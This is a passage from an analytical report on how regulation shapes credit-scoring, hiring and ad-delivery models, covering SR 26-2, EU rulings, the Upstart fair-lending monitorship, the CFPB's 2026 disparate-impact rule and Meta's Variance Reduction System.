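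SR 26-2 also gives banks more flexibility in how they defend a model's design. It says that for some models, measuring interpretability or comparing the model with others may be more practical than evaluating the underlying theory. A bank could use this to justify an unconstrained model with good explanation tools. But SR 26-2 also says that risk increases with a model's complexity, so a simple model still has an advantage.

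If fear of examiners kept credit models simple, banks should now start to loosen the constraints. There is little public evidence yet on whether they have. The adoption surveys don't measure constraints, and FinRegLab's account describes practice before the change. A large bank that began building a new model in April might also still be testing it in December.

Supervisors also remain interested in how banks use AI. *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks hard questions about AI. They asked these questions during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The framework includes credit decisions but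 applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and the law firm Morrison Foerster notes that it doesn't establish supervisory expectations for banks.

Even if lenders do loosen their models, SR 26-2 may not be the cause, because regulators have also been revising Regulation B's rules on discrimination, which could encourage the same change. The duty to give reasons remains and would deter some lenders.

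### Europe

Some European banks use their own models of default risk to calculate how much of their lending they must fund with their own capital, but a supervisor must approve the models first. This capital absorbs losses, and riskier loans require more of it. Under EU rules, the models' ratings are also supposed to play an essential part in the bank's lending decisions, so the approval affects those decisions as well as the capital calculation.

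Most of these banks use regression, and relatively few use decision trees or machine learning, according to European Banking Authority findings reported in Esade's *AI, credit risk management and data protection*. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* cites estimates that machine learning could reduce capital requirements by 12.4% to 17%, or €124m to €170m for a bank that needs €1bn of capital. A bank that forgoes such a large reduction probably doubts that it would get approval to use machine learning, or expects the approval process to be very expensive.

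Banks face other obstacles besides approval. Management Solutions' *Follow-up report on Machine Learning for IRB models*, a consultancy's summary of the authority's work, lists statistical problems and a lack of skills alongside the difficulty of interpreting the models. Finadium's *ECB updates internal models guide for revised Basel framework* reports that the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models. Clearer expectations could make approval easier to predict and encourage banks to try machine learning.

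Banks have adopted AI faster outside capital models. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a strong increase in European banks' use of AI between 2023 and 2024, including for credit scoring. The models usually support a human decision, although banks sometimes automate small retail loans. The ECB also found that banks do not agree on what "explainable" means.

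Two court rulings have strengthened borrowers' rights to an explanation. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. The court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law if a lender relies heavily on the score. A bureau therefore can't avoid the rules on automated decisions by leaving the final step to the lender.

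The second case concerned Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated assessment led a mobile phone operator to refuse a customer a contract of about €10 a month. In February 2025 the court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. The court suggested that the company could tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

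That kind of explanation is easier to give with a monotonic model. If less debt can never raise the predicted risk, a lender can tell a refused applicant that a debt €3,000 lower would have been enough, and that any larger reduction would have worked too. With an unconstrained model, €3,000 less might lead to approval and €5,000 less to another refusal. The European right seems to favour constraints more than the American duty does, because an American lender only has to name a factor, but neither requires them.

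The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and adds duties for them, including documentation, risk management and human oversight. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. European banks were using regression long before either date, so the duties can't explain why they chose it.

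The act could still affect which models banks choose next. According to a summary by the consultancy iason, the ECB wants lawmakers to clarify that logistic regression used for credit scoring should generally not count as high-risk, because it is transparent and well established. A bank could then avoid the extra duties by keeping logistic regression. A boosted-tree model presumably wouldn't qualify, even with monotonic constraints, because it isn't logistic regression.

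### Do constraints pay for themselves?

Lenders might keep constraints for commercial reasons even without any of these rules. *Trusted AI*, a blog post from the credit-score company FICO, calls reasonable model behaviour an absolute requirement for winning the confidence of lenders, customers and regulators, and presents monotonicity as the way to get that behaviour. The post also describes FICO's own neural networks, in which each hidden feature can combine at most two inputs. FICO sells constrained models, so it gains if lenders believe they need constraints.

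The post is weak evidence about what borrowers prefer, because it offers no data on that. It is somewhat better evidence that lenders want to buy constrained models. But lenders may want them because of their regulators, and FICO doesn't separate that motive from others.

Clearer notices seem to have some value to lenders. FinRegLab reports that they can reduce complaints, which cost money to handle. But few lenders test the wording of their notices on customers, and more probably would if borrowers' reactions were a major reason for constraining models.

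Stability is a more convincing benefit. Constraints can stop a model from learning noise, and at Intuit they made the credit model more accurate. Banks also say they use fewer inputs to avoid overfitting, in which a model fits past data too closely and does badly on new cases. Fewer inputs also save work, because each input's data must be checked for as long as the model runs. These savings would exist without a regulator, although a supervisor's demand for thorough validation makes them larger.

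Savings on validation probably matter most to small lenders. In the earlier QuickBooks Capital example, a slightly less accurate model cost about $77,000, or 5 basis points of the money lent. A simpler model would roughly pay for itself if it saved one analyst's salary. A bank with $100bn of loans would lose $50m at the same rate, but its validation wouldn't cost hundreds of times more. Even if the loss were a tenth as large, which is possible because monotonic constraints reduce accuracy so little on big datasets, the bank would need $5m of savings to break even. So a large bank needs some other reason to accept the loss, such as a more stable model or less trouble with its supervisor.

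Comparing banks with other lenders suggests that supervision is one reason for keeping constrained models. Both must give reasons for denying credit under Regulation B, but banks face much closer oversight of their models. FinRegLab finds that banks tend to prefer models with fewer inputs, while nonbank lenders are more likely to use thousands. Cometa's *Fintech and traditional banks supervisory perspectives* similarly associates regression and scorecards with traditional banks, and tree-based models or neural networks with fintech companies.

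The comparison is imperfect because nonbank lenders may serve more people with little credit history, for whom extra data are especially useful, and they don't have decades of old systems to replace. The comparison is also more about the number and type of inputs than about monotonic constraints, which a lender can apply to a model of any size.

American financial institutions adopted machine learning for fraud detection decades ago but moved more slowly in credit, especially at banks. FinRegLab attributes the delay to both regulatory and technical considerations. Fraudsters also change their methods constantly, so a flexible model may be more useful for detecting fraud than for credit decisions.

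On this evidence, supervision probably explains much of why large banks keep their models small, and the duty to give reasons explains why lenders of all kinds look for patterns they can put into words. Lenders' use of monotonic constraints depends less on either, because the constraints reduce accuracy only slightly and can make a model more reliable. If SR 26-2 leads banks to change their models, they will probably add inputs before they drop the constraint that predicted risk cannot fall as late payments rise.

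## What happens when a fairer lending or hiring model is less accurate?

A lender that gives up accuracy to narrow the gap in approvals between racial groups can't count on getting a more reliable model, as it might with a monotonic constraint. It is therefore more likely to need an outside reason to do so. In the United States, that reason has mostly been disparate impact, a legal theory under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group, even unintentionally.

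Intentional discrimination is a separate violation, called disparate treatment. A lender commits it by using race as a model input, or by using a close proxy, which is an input that predicts default mainly because it correlates with race. A model with no such inputs can still have a disparate impact if, for example, it favours long credit histories and one group has shorter histories on average.

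Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), a civil rights law firm's report on one company's model, divides the legal test into three steps:

1. Does the model cause disproportionate harm to a protected group?
2. Does the model serve a legitimate business need?
3. Is there a less discriminatory alternative, a model that still meets the business need but with smaller disparities?

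In court, the lender has to show that its model serves a business need, and the person suing has to show that a less discriminatory alternative would serve it too. Predicting default accurately would probably count as a business need, so most of the argument about credit models is over the alternative.

Neither courts nor agencies have ever set a number for how much accuracy a lender must give up. For decades, the test in the official commentary on Regulation B was whether the lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by means with less disparate impact. Some courts have required an "equally effective" alternative, and one of them took this to mean comparable, not identical. The OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring, since withdrawn, referred to replacing an input with a comparably predictive one.

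### How a search for a fairer model works

Many models can predict the same data about equally well, and some may be fairer than others. For example, two inputs may carry nearly the same information about default, but one may differ much more between racial groups. If the lender drops that input, the model loses little accuracy and the gap in approval rates narrows.

To search for an alternative, a lender trains hundreds of models with different inputs and settings. It measures the accuracy of each and compares the groups' approval rates:

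*adverse impact ratio = approval rate of the protected group ÷ approval rate of the comparison group*

A ratio of 1 means equal approval rates. None of the models uses race as an input. The lender uses race, or an estimate of it from surnames and addresses, only to compare the results.

Suppose a lender's search produces these models, with invented numbers:

| Model | AUC | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Adverse impact ratio |
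|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.800 | 60% | 48% | 0.80 |
| A | 0.799 | 60% | 49% | 0.82 |
| B | 0.797 | 60% | 52% | 0.87 |
| C | 0.794 | 60% | 51% | 0.85 |
| D | 0.791 | 60% | 55% | 0.92 |

The lender plots each model's AUC against its ratio. It can discard model C because B is both more accurate and fairer. Among the current model, A, B and D, the lender can raise the ratio only by accepting a lower AUC.

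The measured AUCs are uncertain, though. The lender tests its current model on five separate sets of borrowers and gets AUCs of 0.788, 0.796, 0.800, 0.804 and 0.812. The average is 0.800, with a standard error (the typical error in such an average) of 0.004. If the lender treats any model within one standard error of this average (0.796 to 0.804) as comparable to the current one, A and B both qualify, and it picks B because B has the higher ratio. Model D is fairer still but falls outside that range. A lender that accepts no measured loss in AUC keeps its current model.

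### What the monitor found at Upstart

Upstart runs an online lending platform that uses a model to decide who gets a consumer loan and at what interest rate. Banks and investors fund the loans. The model uses some unusual data, including where applicants went to college. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, concluded in a report that similar applicants paid more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this.

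After a demand letter and several months of talks, Upstart reached an agreement in December 2020 with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation. The three appointed Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Relman Colfax brought in Sentrana, a machine-learning company, and Bernard Siskin, a statistician at the consultancy BLDS, and published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024.

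Upstart changed its use of college data before any testing began. According to the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the company switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to using graduates' average income. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group. If graduates of one of these colleges earn 10% more than the average for such colleges, the model treats them as earning 10% more than the average for all other colleges.

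The monitor then compared approval rates, treating an adverse impact ratio below 0.90 as enough to justify a search for alternatives. The ratio for Black applicants was below that level in early 2021, the third quarter of 2021 and early 2022. Women were also approved less often than men, but their ratio stayed above 0.90, as did the ratio for Hispanic applicants. The monitor found no sign that individual inputs were acting as proxies for race, national origin, sex or age. It added that, in its experience, it isn't unusual for a credit model to have such a gap for at least one group, and that a gap alone doesn't show a violation.

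For the search, the monitor used Upstart's own measure of error, which covers both defaults and early repayment, because investors lose expected interest when borrowers repay early. The public reports don't include the measure's scale, but the standard error of the current model's average was 10 points. The monitor accepted alternatives whose error was up to 10 points higher. This is a fairly narrow band, since a fresh test of the current model would land outside it about a third of the time.

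Most of the candidates were far too inaccurate or no fairer. The monitor concentrated on two:

| Change from the current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Adverse impact ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
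| Their annual rate of return | 0.45 percentage points lower | 1.27 percentage points lower |

The monitor, Relman Colfax, would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished. The monitor therefore recommended that Upstart run the same search on later versions and adopt any fairer model inside the band.

The profit figures probably overstate the loss. The monitor calculated them by assuming that the current model's predictions were exactly right, so any model that disagreed with it was likely to look worse. But all three models predicted too many defaults when the monitor checked them against past loans. The figures also leave out any profit from refused applicants who would have repaid.

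A test on later loans also suggests that the loss of accuracy was small. The monitor trained a baseline model and a fairer one on loans made before December 2018. The fairer model's error was 8.9 points higher on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. The monitor split the 2019 loans into five groups, and the fairer model did better in two of them. The test is not conclusive, because the monitor had chosen which inputs to remove using data up to 2021, including the test loans, and it used a simpler model than Upstart's.

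Model 2 was about as good as the current model at identifying defaulters, so using it probably wouldn't have harmed many more borrowers by giving them loans they couldn't repay. Model 4 wrongly labelled fewer good borrowers as likely defaulters, but it also missed more of the people who did default.

### Why Upstart refused

Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations. It now tests for disparities before every model update and searches for alternatives when a group falls below the 0.90 threshold. But it refused to treat models inside the band as comparable, saying this would reduce accuracy too much.

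Upstart's argument was partly commercial. A traditional bank might tolerate a small loss of accuracy, but Upstart depends on money from banks and investors who care a great deal about how well it predicts risk. Under Model 2, more people would have taken loans, so Upstart would have collected more fees, but its partners would have earned less. If the partners then moved their money elsewhere, Upstart could have lost far more than it gained. Its refusal to adopt Model 2 is good evidence that extra revenue isn't always enough to make a firm adopt a fairer model.

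The other part was statistical. Upstart tests two models on the same sets of borrowers and looks at the difference between them. Suppose model B in the invented example has AUCs of 0.785, 0.794, 0.797, 0.800 and 0.809 on the five sets. B does worse than the current model on every set, by 0.003 on average. The standard error of that difference is only about 0.0003, because borrowers who are hard for one model to predict are usually hard for the other. B is therefore clearly less accurate by Upstart's method, but comparable by the monitor's, because its average AUC of 0.797 is inside the band.

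Upstart seems right that a direct comparison is the better way to find out which model is more accurate. But the monitor was asking whether the difference was big enough to matter to the business. Upstart's test can't show that, because with enough data it would detect a difference far too small to affect profit.

The monitor's band isn't a very good answer either, because its width depends on how much testing the lender does, which doesn't change how much accuracy the lender needs. Five test sets gave a band of 10 points. The 15 or more that Upstart normally uses would have given a band of about 5 points, though the monitor thought that was too narrow. A limit on lost profit might have been easier to defend, although the two sides would still have had to agree on how to estimate the loss. Model 2 would have passed with either band, so this weakness didn't decide the case.

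Upstart usually wants an improvement of at least one point before it updates a model, so it apparently regards smaller differences as unimportant. Model 2's accuracy, however, fell by almost five points.

The monitor, Relman Colfax, was mainly worried that a lender that refused any measured loss of accuracy would rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, and that even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing". Developers tune the current model to do as well as possible on one measure, so a fairer model will nearly always do slightly worse on it. Upstart replied that its approach can reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor didn't verify this.

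Both sides could claim some legal support. The monitor thought a court would probably accept its band, but conceded that a court might require an alternative to be as accurate as the original. No court had decided a comparable case, so the penalty Upstart risked by refusing was hard to estimate.

One of the two other ways Upstart offered to reduce disparities was adversarial debiasing, in which a second model detects disparities in the lending model and feeds back corrections during training. Upstart planned to use it when a group's ratio fell below 0.80 or when the lending model overestimated a group's risk. Upstart cited running costs as its reason for not using the technique more widely. The monitor wanted Upstart to use it whenever the ratio fell below 0.90.

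The other was a special purpose credit programme, which US law allows lenders to create for disadvantaged groups. Upstart would have offered lower interest rates to certain applicants, chosen by neighbourhood, if its lending partners agreed. Such a programme leaves the risk model as accurate as before, but the lender gives up some interest income. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to collaborate on the programme or endorse it, without taking a position on its merits. The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the main dispute unresolved.

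So Upstart kept the search but not the rule that would have made it give up accuracy. Unless the company's claims about its own method are right, this is close to adoption in name only. Other lenders have gone further. Some set a limit on the accuracy they will give up, such as a 5% fall in K-S, often because they already tolerate a fall of that size before rebuilding a model. Relman Colfax reports that some would accept bigger losses than it recommended to Upstart. It doesn't name them, but its team had experience of other lenders' testing, and its report is the best available evidence that searches that gave up accuracy survived in commercial lending. They survived while lenders could still be sued for disparate impact under federal credit law.

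### The 2026 change to federal credit law

That changed on 22 April 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't authorise disparate-impact liability. The rule's effective date is 21 July, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Intentional discrimination remains illegal, including deliberately using a neutral-looking input as a proxy for race.

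In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB starts its argument with the wording of the act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The employment and housing laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims also refer to the effects of an action, and the agency finds no such language in the credit act. Regulation B had recognised these claims since 1977 because congressional committee reports supported them, but the agency gives those reports less weight than the text.

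The CFPB also worried that the threat of liability might lead lenders to consider race when designing their policies, in order to avoid a statistical gap, or to give up on a cheaper or more innovative method because they can't predict its effect on each group. A search for alternatives does involve considering race, because the lender chooses the model partly by comparing results for racial groups, even though the model never sees an applicant's race.

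Opponents sued in Washington in May. Their complaint, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2026), argues that "on the basis of" does refer to effects, because the Supreme Court used similar words in the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. It adds that Congress considered bills in 1995 and 1997 to limit the credit act to intentional discrimination and passed neither. The plaintiffs also argue that a model trained on past lending can repeat old discrimination without anyone intending it, which a ban on intentional discrimination wouldn't catch.

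Two more organisations sued in Massachusetts in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit act covers disparate impact, so the courts may still reject the agency's reading.

The same rule sharply limits special purpose credit programmes at for-profit lenders, especially those based on race, national origin or sex. In June the agency also withdrew its guidance on setting up such programmes, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026). Upstart's proposal would have selected people by neighbourhood, so the new limits might not have ruled it out.

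Lenders with existing programmes now face opposing pressure from federal and state governments. The federal housing department has been investigating Wells Fargo programmes that aim to expand homeownership among households of colour. In November, the California Attorney General's Office announced that California had joined other states in writing to the bank to oppose the investigation (*Attorney General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices*, 2026).

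### Which laws still apply

The Fair Housing Act still covers home loans, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the act allows disparate-impact claims. In January the housing department proposed deleting its disparate-impact regulations and leaving the matter to the courts (HUD, 2026). The proposal still wasn't final in August, when the department reopened it for comments and also proposed removing disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal funds (HUD, 2026). Deleting the regulations wouldn't overturn the 2015 ruling, but it might make lawsuits harder to predict. The act covers home financing, so it offers little help to someone refused an ordinary personal loan.

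State law partly fills the gap. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5m settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its model for disparate impact, and that one of its inputs, the average default rate at an applicant's college, disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest agreed to set up fair-lending testing. Upstart's case also involved college data, but in Earnest's a public authority required both the testing and a payment.

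New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, sued to block it in September 2026. The group says the rule requires a home lender to prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed, whereas federal law requires the person suing to prove that one did (Romero 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). If that is right, a lender in New Jersey has a much stronger reason to search for such alternatives, because without a search it would have little to show a court.

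The trade group argues that the safest way to comply is to make race-conscious decisions, which federal law forbids. The CFPB's objection is similar. The kind of search described above reduces the problem because the chosen model applies the same formula to every applicant, but race is still a factor in choosing the model. No judge had ruled on the suit when Romero's report appeared.

### Have lenders stopped searching?

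The 2026 rule is a natural test of why lenders kept running these searches. If they did so mainly for fear of being sued under federal credit law, they should now search less.

There is some evidence that they do. Two of the plaintiffs in the Washington lawsuit, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fair-lending analysis. BLDS worked on the Upstart monitorship, and SolasAI makes software that helps lenders find and reduce bias in their models. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance complaint, both have lost work as lenders cut back on these services or stop buying them. The plaintiffs filed the complaint in May, nearly two months before the change was due to take effect, so some lenders apparently cut back in anticipation.

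This is an allegation by companies that need to show harm to sue, and some of their former clients may have moved the work in-house. Still, the two firms are well placed to know whether lenders are buying less testing, and their account fits the idea that lenders bought it mainly because of liability.

The Mortgage Bankers Association's suit suggests the opposite trend where state law is strict. Romero reports that the group says every member lending in New Jersey must now spend money checking whether its underwriting and pricing produce uneven results. The group, too, has a reason to stress the cost. Neither suit shows whether any lender has adopted or abandoned a fairer model, which matters more than how much testing lenders buy.

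Some lenders might keep searching for fairer models for their own benefit. One industry commenter told the CFPB that lenders already have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy borrowers and to find policies that needlessly exclude them. That incentive is a reason to adopt a fairer model that is at least as accurate, but it doesn't explain why a lender would accept a less accurate one.

National lenders may also find it easier to use one model everywhere than to build a separate one for New Jersey. In that case, a few strict states could keep searches going across the country. Lenders may also expect a later administration to reverse the rule, so continued searching in 2026 wouldn't prove that they no longer worry about federal law.

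### Hiring

Employers in the United States face a similar legal test. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission developed the four-fifths rule of thumb for spotting adverse impact. If 50% of men and 38% of women pass a test, the ratio is 0.76, which is below 0.80 and calls for a closer look. The monitor at Upstart used a stricter threshold of 0.90. Relman Colfax also cites the commission's guidance that if two selection methods are "substantially equally valid", the employer should choose the one with less adverse impact.

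The company pymetrics built the four-fifths guideline into its product. It scored job applicants on how they played a set of short computer games, using models trained on an employer's existing staff. Before releasing a model, pymetrics checked it against the guideline on people whose race and gender it knew, and reworked the model if it failed. Researchers at Northeastern University audited this process and, in a 2021 paper written with pymetrics employees, confirmed that the company's code carried out the check.

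The audit is useful evidence that a vendor was running a fairness test in a commercial product. But pymetrics paid for it, and the researchers didn't examine how well the models predicted performance at work, so it doesn't show how much the fairness test reduced accuracy. It also covers a single moment, so it can't show how long the practice lasted. Vendors have a reason to run such tests, because employers don't want to be sued over a hiring tool.

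Employers used to have a more direct technique. In the 1980s many state employment offices reported scores on a federal aptitude test as percentiles within each applicant's own racial group. If a raw score of 280 was higher than 70% of Black applicants' scores but only 45% of white applicants' scores, a Black applicant who scored 280 would get a 70 and a white applicant would get a 45. Employers who hired from the top of the adjusted list hired a more diverse group, but the adjusted scores predicted performance somewhat less accurately than the raw scores.

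The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned employers from adjusting test scores, or using different pass marks, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also wrote disparate impact into employment law, which increased the pressure for fairer results while outlawing one of the simplest ways to get them. Employers stopped adjusting scores because of the law rather than because the practice reduced accuracy.

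Employers could still use banding, which treats scores as equal if they differ by no more than the test's margin of error. If the margin is five points, an employer may treat everyone from 90 to 95 as tied and choose among them on other grounds. Federal appeals courts accepted banding in 1992 and 2001, and Relman Colfax used those decisions to support its band for Upstart. Banding applies the same rule to candidates of every race, and the employer ignores only score differences that the test can't measure reliably.

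## What did a court settlement and later lawsuits change in Meta's ranking systems?

Online advertising models influence who learns that a flat, a job or a loan is available, whereas a lender's model judges people who have already applied. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, built a system to even out the audiences of housing ads after the US government sued it in 2022. Outside researchers have since measured the system's drawbacks.

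### How an ad auction can skew an audience

When someone opens Facebook or Instagram, the ads aimed at that person compete in an auction for the space. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for each ad's score:

*total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score*

The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking the ad. Advertisers generally give Meta a budget, and its software sets the bid for each person.

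Suppose a landlord advertises a flat to everyone in a city, and the software bids $5 for a click. The model predicts a 2% chance of a click for one woman and a 1.4% chance for one man. The quality score adds 2 cents. The ad's total value is 12 cents for the woman (5 × 0.02 + 0.02) and 9 cents for the man. If the best competing ad is worth 10 cents for both of them, the woman sees the ad for the flat and the man sees the competing ad.

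If women in the city are slightly more likely on average to click on the landlord's ad, that difference affects thousands of decisions about whom to show it to, and most of the people who see it are women. This happens even though the landlord targeted everyone, and the predictions may all be right. A more accurate model can make the skew worse because it picks up small differences between groups more reliably. Correcting the skew makes the system less accurate at choosing who will respond, because it has to show the ad to some people who are less likely to do so.

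### The 2022 settlement

The US housing department investigated Meta's housing ads and referred the case to the Justice Department, which sued on 21 June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act. The complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on characteristics the act protects, such as race and sex, to choose who would see housing ads. A federal court in New York approved a settlement six days later.

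Under the settlement terms listed on the Justice Department's page for *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the act allowed at the time. For housing ads, it stopped using Special Ad Audience, a tool that showed ads to people who resembled other users. It could no longer offer housing advertisers any targeting options that describe or relate to protected characteristics. It also had to build the Variance Reduction System to bring the demographics of an ad's audience closer to those of the people eligible to see it.

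In January 2023 the Justice Department and Meta agreed on numerical targets for the system. The department announced that the court would supervise Meta's compliance until 27 June 2026, and that this was the first time a court had overseen the company's ad targeting and delivery.

The $115,054 penalty was far too small to explain why Meta complied. A firm weighing lost profit against expected penalties would hardly notice that amount, even if it had to pay it every year. The court's supervision probably mattered more, because a company that disobeys a court judgment risks further sanctions that aren't subject to the act's limit on penalties. Settling also spared Meta a trial over how its ranking works. The cost of complying turned out to fall mostly on advertisers.

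### How the Variance Reduction System works

The system starts from an ad's eligible audience. This is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days. Each showing of an ad is an impression, and Meta calculates two shares for every demographic group:

*eligible ratio = impressions of all ads shown to the group's eligible members in the last 30 days ÷ impressions of all ads shown to the whole eligible audience*

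*delivery ratio = impressions of this ad shown to the group ÷ all impressions of this ad*

Because the eligible ratio counts impressions and not people, a group whose members spend more time on Facebook gets a larger share. The system then compares the two ratios:

*variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|*

This variance, which differs from the one statisticians use, is roughly the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups for the delivery ratios to match the eligible ratios. Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, and the landlord's ad has 1,000 impressions, 600 of them to women. The delivery ratios are 0.6 for women and 0.4 for men, so the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. Moving 100 impressions from women to men would bring it to zero.

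Meta calculates a separate variance for race, with four groups: African American, Hispanic, White and everyone else. Users state their own gender, but Meta has to estimate race from surnames and ZIP codes. It also adds noise to its measurements to protect privacy.

While the ad runs, the system measures the variance at intervals, and a machine-learning module adjusts the bid for each potential viewer up or down. Meta trained the module on past data to predict which adjustment would reduce the variance. The module receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer, but not the viewer's race or gender. The summary presumably carries some information about race and gender, or the adjustments couldn't work.

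In the landlord's case, the module might raise the bid for the man by 20%, to $6. The ad's total value for him then rises from 9 cents to 10.4 cents (6 × 0.014 + 0.02), which beats the competing ad, so he sees the ad for the flat. The landlord has paid for an impression with a 1.4% chance of a click, when the unadjusted auction would have spent the money on people more likely to click. Meta doesn't tell the landlord about the adjustment or what it cost.

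### Targets and outside review

The settlement doesn't require a low variance for every ad. It sets coverage targets, meaning the percentage of housing ads whose variance must be below 10% or 5%. A consultancy, Guidehouse, checked the results every four months. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers January to April 2024:

| Variance | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Achieved | Target, ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Achieved |
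|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 90.2% | 94.2% | 91.7% | 95.5% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 78.3% | 84.2% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 82.9% |
| Race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 59.5% | 61.0% | 64.3% |

Meta met every target, but it cleared the race targets by only one to three percentage points. Meta may be adjusting bids little more than the settlement requires, or race may be harder to balance because Meta has to estimate it.

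Guidehouse's own calculations matched Meta's to within a tenth of a percentage point on all eight measures. This confirms Meta's arithmetic, but Guidehouse started from totals that Meta had supplied for each ad. Guidehouse also tested parts of the process on artificial data. Meta had already discovered through such tests that some of its samples of eligible users were too small, and it fixed the problem in January 2024. Guidehouse also found that Meta had excluded some ads because advertisers had labelled them as both housing and something else. It recalculated the results with those ads included and concluded that Meta still met its targets.

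Imana and colleagues think the review is too weak. Meta proposed and pays the reviewer, Guidehouse, although the Justice Department had to consent. Guidehouse runs no test ads, so it can do little to check whether the impressions went where Meta reported. It also receives no information about costs, so a system that met every target by making housing ads much more expensive would still pass.

The targets count impressions, so if equal numbers of men and women are eligible to see an ad, its variance is zero even when 100 men see it once each and one woman sees it 100 times. The targets also give an ad with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million, so Meta could comply without adjusting its largest campaigns.

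Meta's target for race lets about 19% of ads exceed a variance of 10%. Imana and colleagues looked at nearly 33,000 political ads that ran on Meta's platforms in 2024 and found that the largest 19% had 79% of all impressions. Meta could therefore exempt its largest campaigns and still meet the target, though there is no evidence that it does, and housing ads may be more even in size.

### What an independent test found

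Imana and colleagues ran each ad twice, once labelled as housing, which turned the system on, and once without the label. They couldn't use real housing ads because Meta requires the label on those and may reject ads that lack it. So they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product.

Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, which include race and gender. Each list of 30,000 people had equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Six ads, two characteristics (race and gender) and three separate audiences made 36 pairs.

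The system reduced the variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 race pairs, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Gender needed less correction because 15 of the 18 gender pairs were already below 5%.

The evidence on race is good but slightly circular. Outsiders can't see the eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of all the ads that ran with the system, then compared the same ads with that average. A low variance shows that the system gave very different ads similar audiences, but not that those audiences matched Meta's actual baseline. Still, the change was large for the hair product ad, whose share of impressions going to Black users fell from 60–65% without the system to 43–44% with it.

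The system also reduced the ads' average reach by 9.82% across the 36 pairs and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. With a fixed budget, these figures measure nearly the same loss. An ad that reached 1,000 people for $20 would now reach about 900 for the same amount.

The hair product ad also showed that an audience can become more balanced without including more people from the group that was missing out. In four of its six pairs, the ad reached fewer people in both of the groups being compared, which researchers call levelling down.

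Meta collected the same $20 whether the system was on or off. It would lose revenue only if advertisers noticed the worse results and spent less, and they can't see the adjustments. People looking for a flat are also worse off if the ad no longer reaches them. Meta's use of the system is therefore weak evidence that a company will accept lower accuracy when it bears the loss itself.

The true cost to advertisers could be higher or lower than 12%. The study counted people reached, not clicks, and the system moves impressions towards people with a lower predicted chance of clicking. The paired ads ran on different audiences to avoid competing with each other, so they may have faced different competitors. The study's one-day, $20 campaigns may also behave differently from month-long ones, especially since the system took a few hours to start working.

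### Where the law didn't require it

Meta voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit ads, which the settlement didn't cover. The extension allows a useful comparison because Meta ran what it described as the same framework with and without binding targets.

Imana and colleagues reran the hair product ad on three audiences with an employment or credit label. Black users received 55–60% of the impressions, much closer to the 60–65% without a label than to the 43–44% with the housing label. The estimated baseline was 42%, so a share of 55% gives a variance of 13%. The variance stayed above 10% for both labels on every audience.

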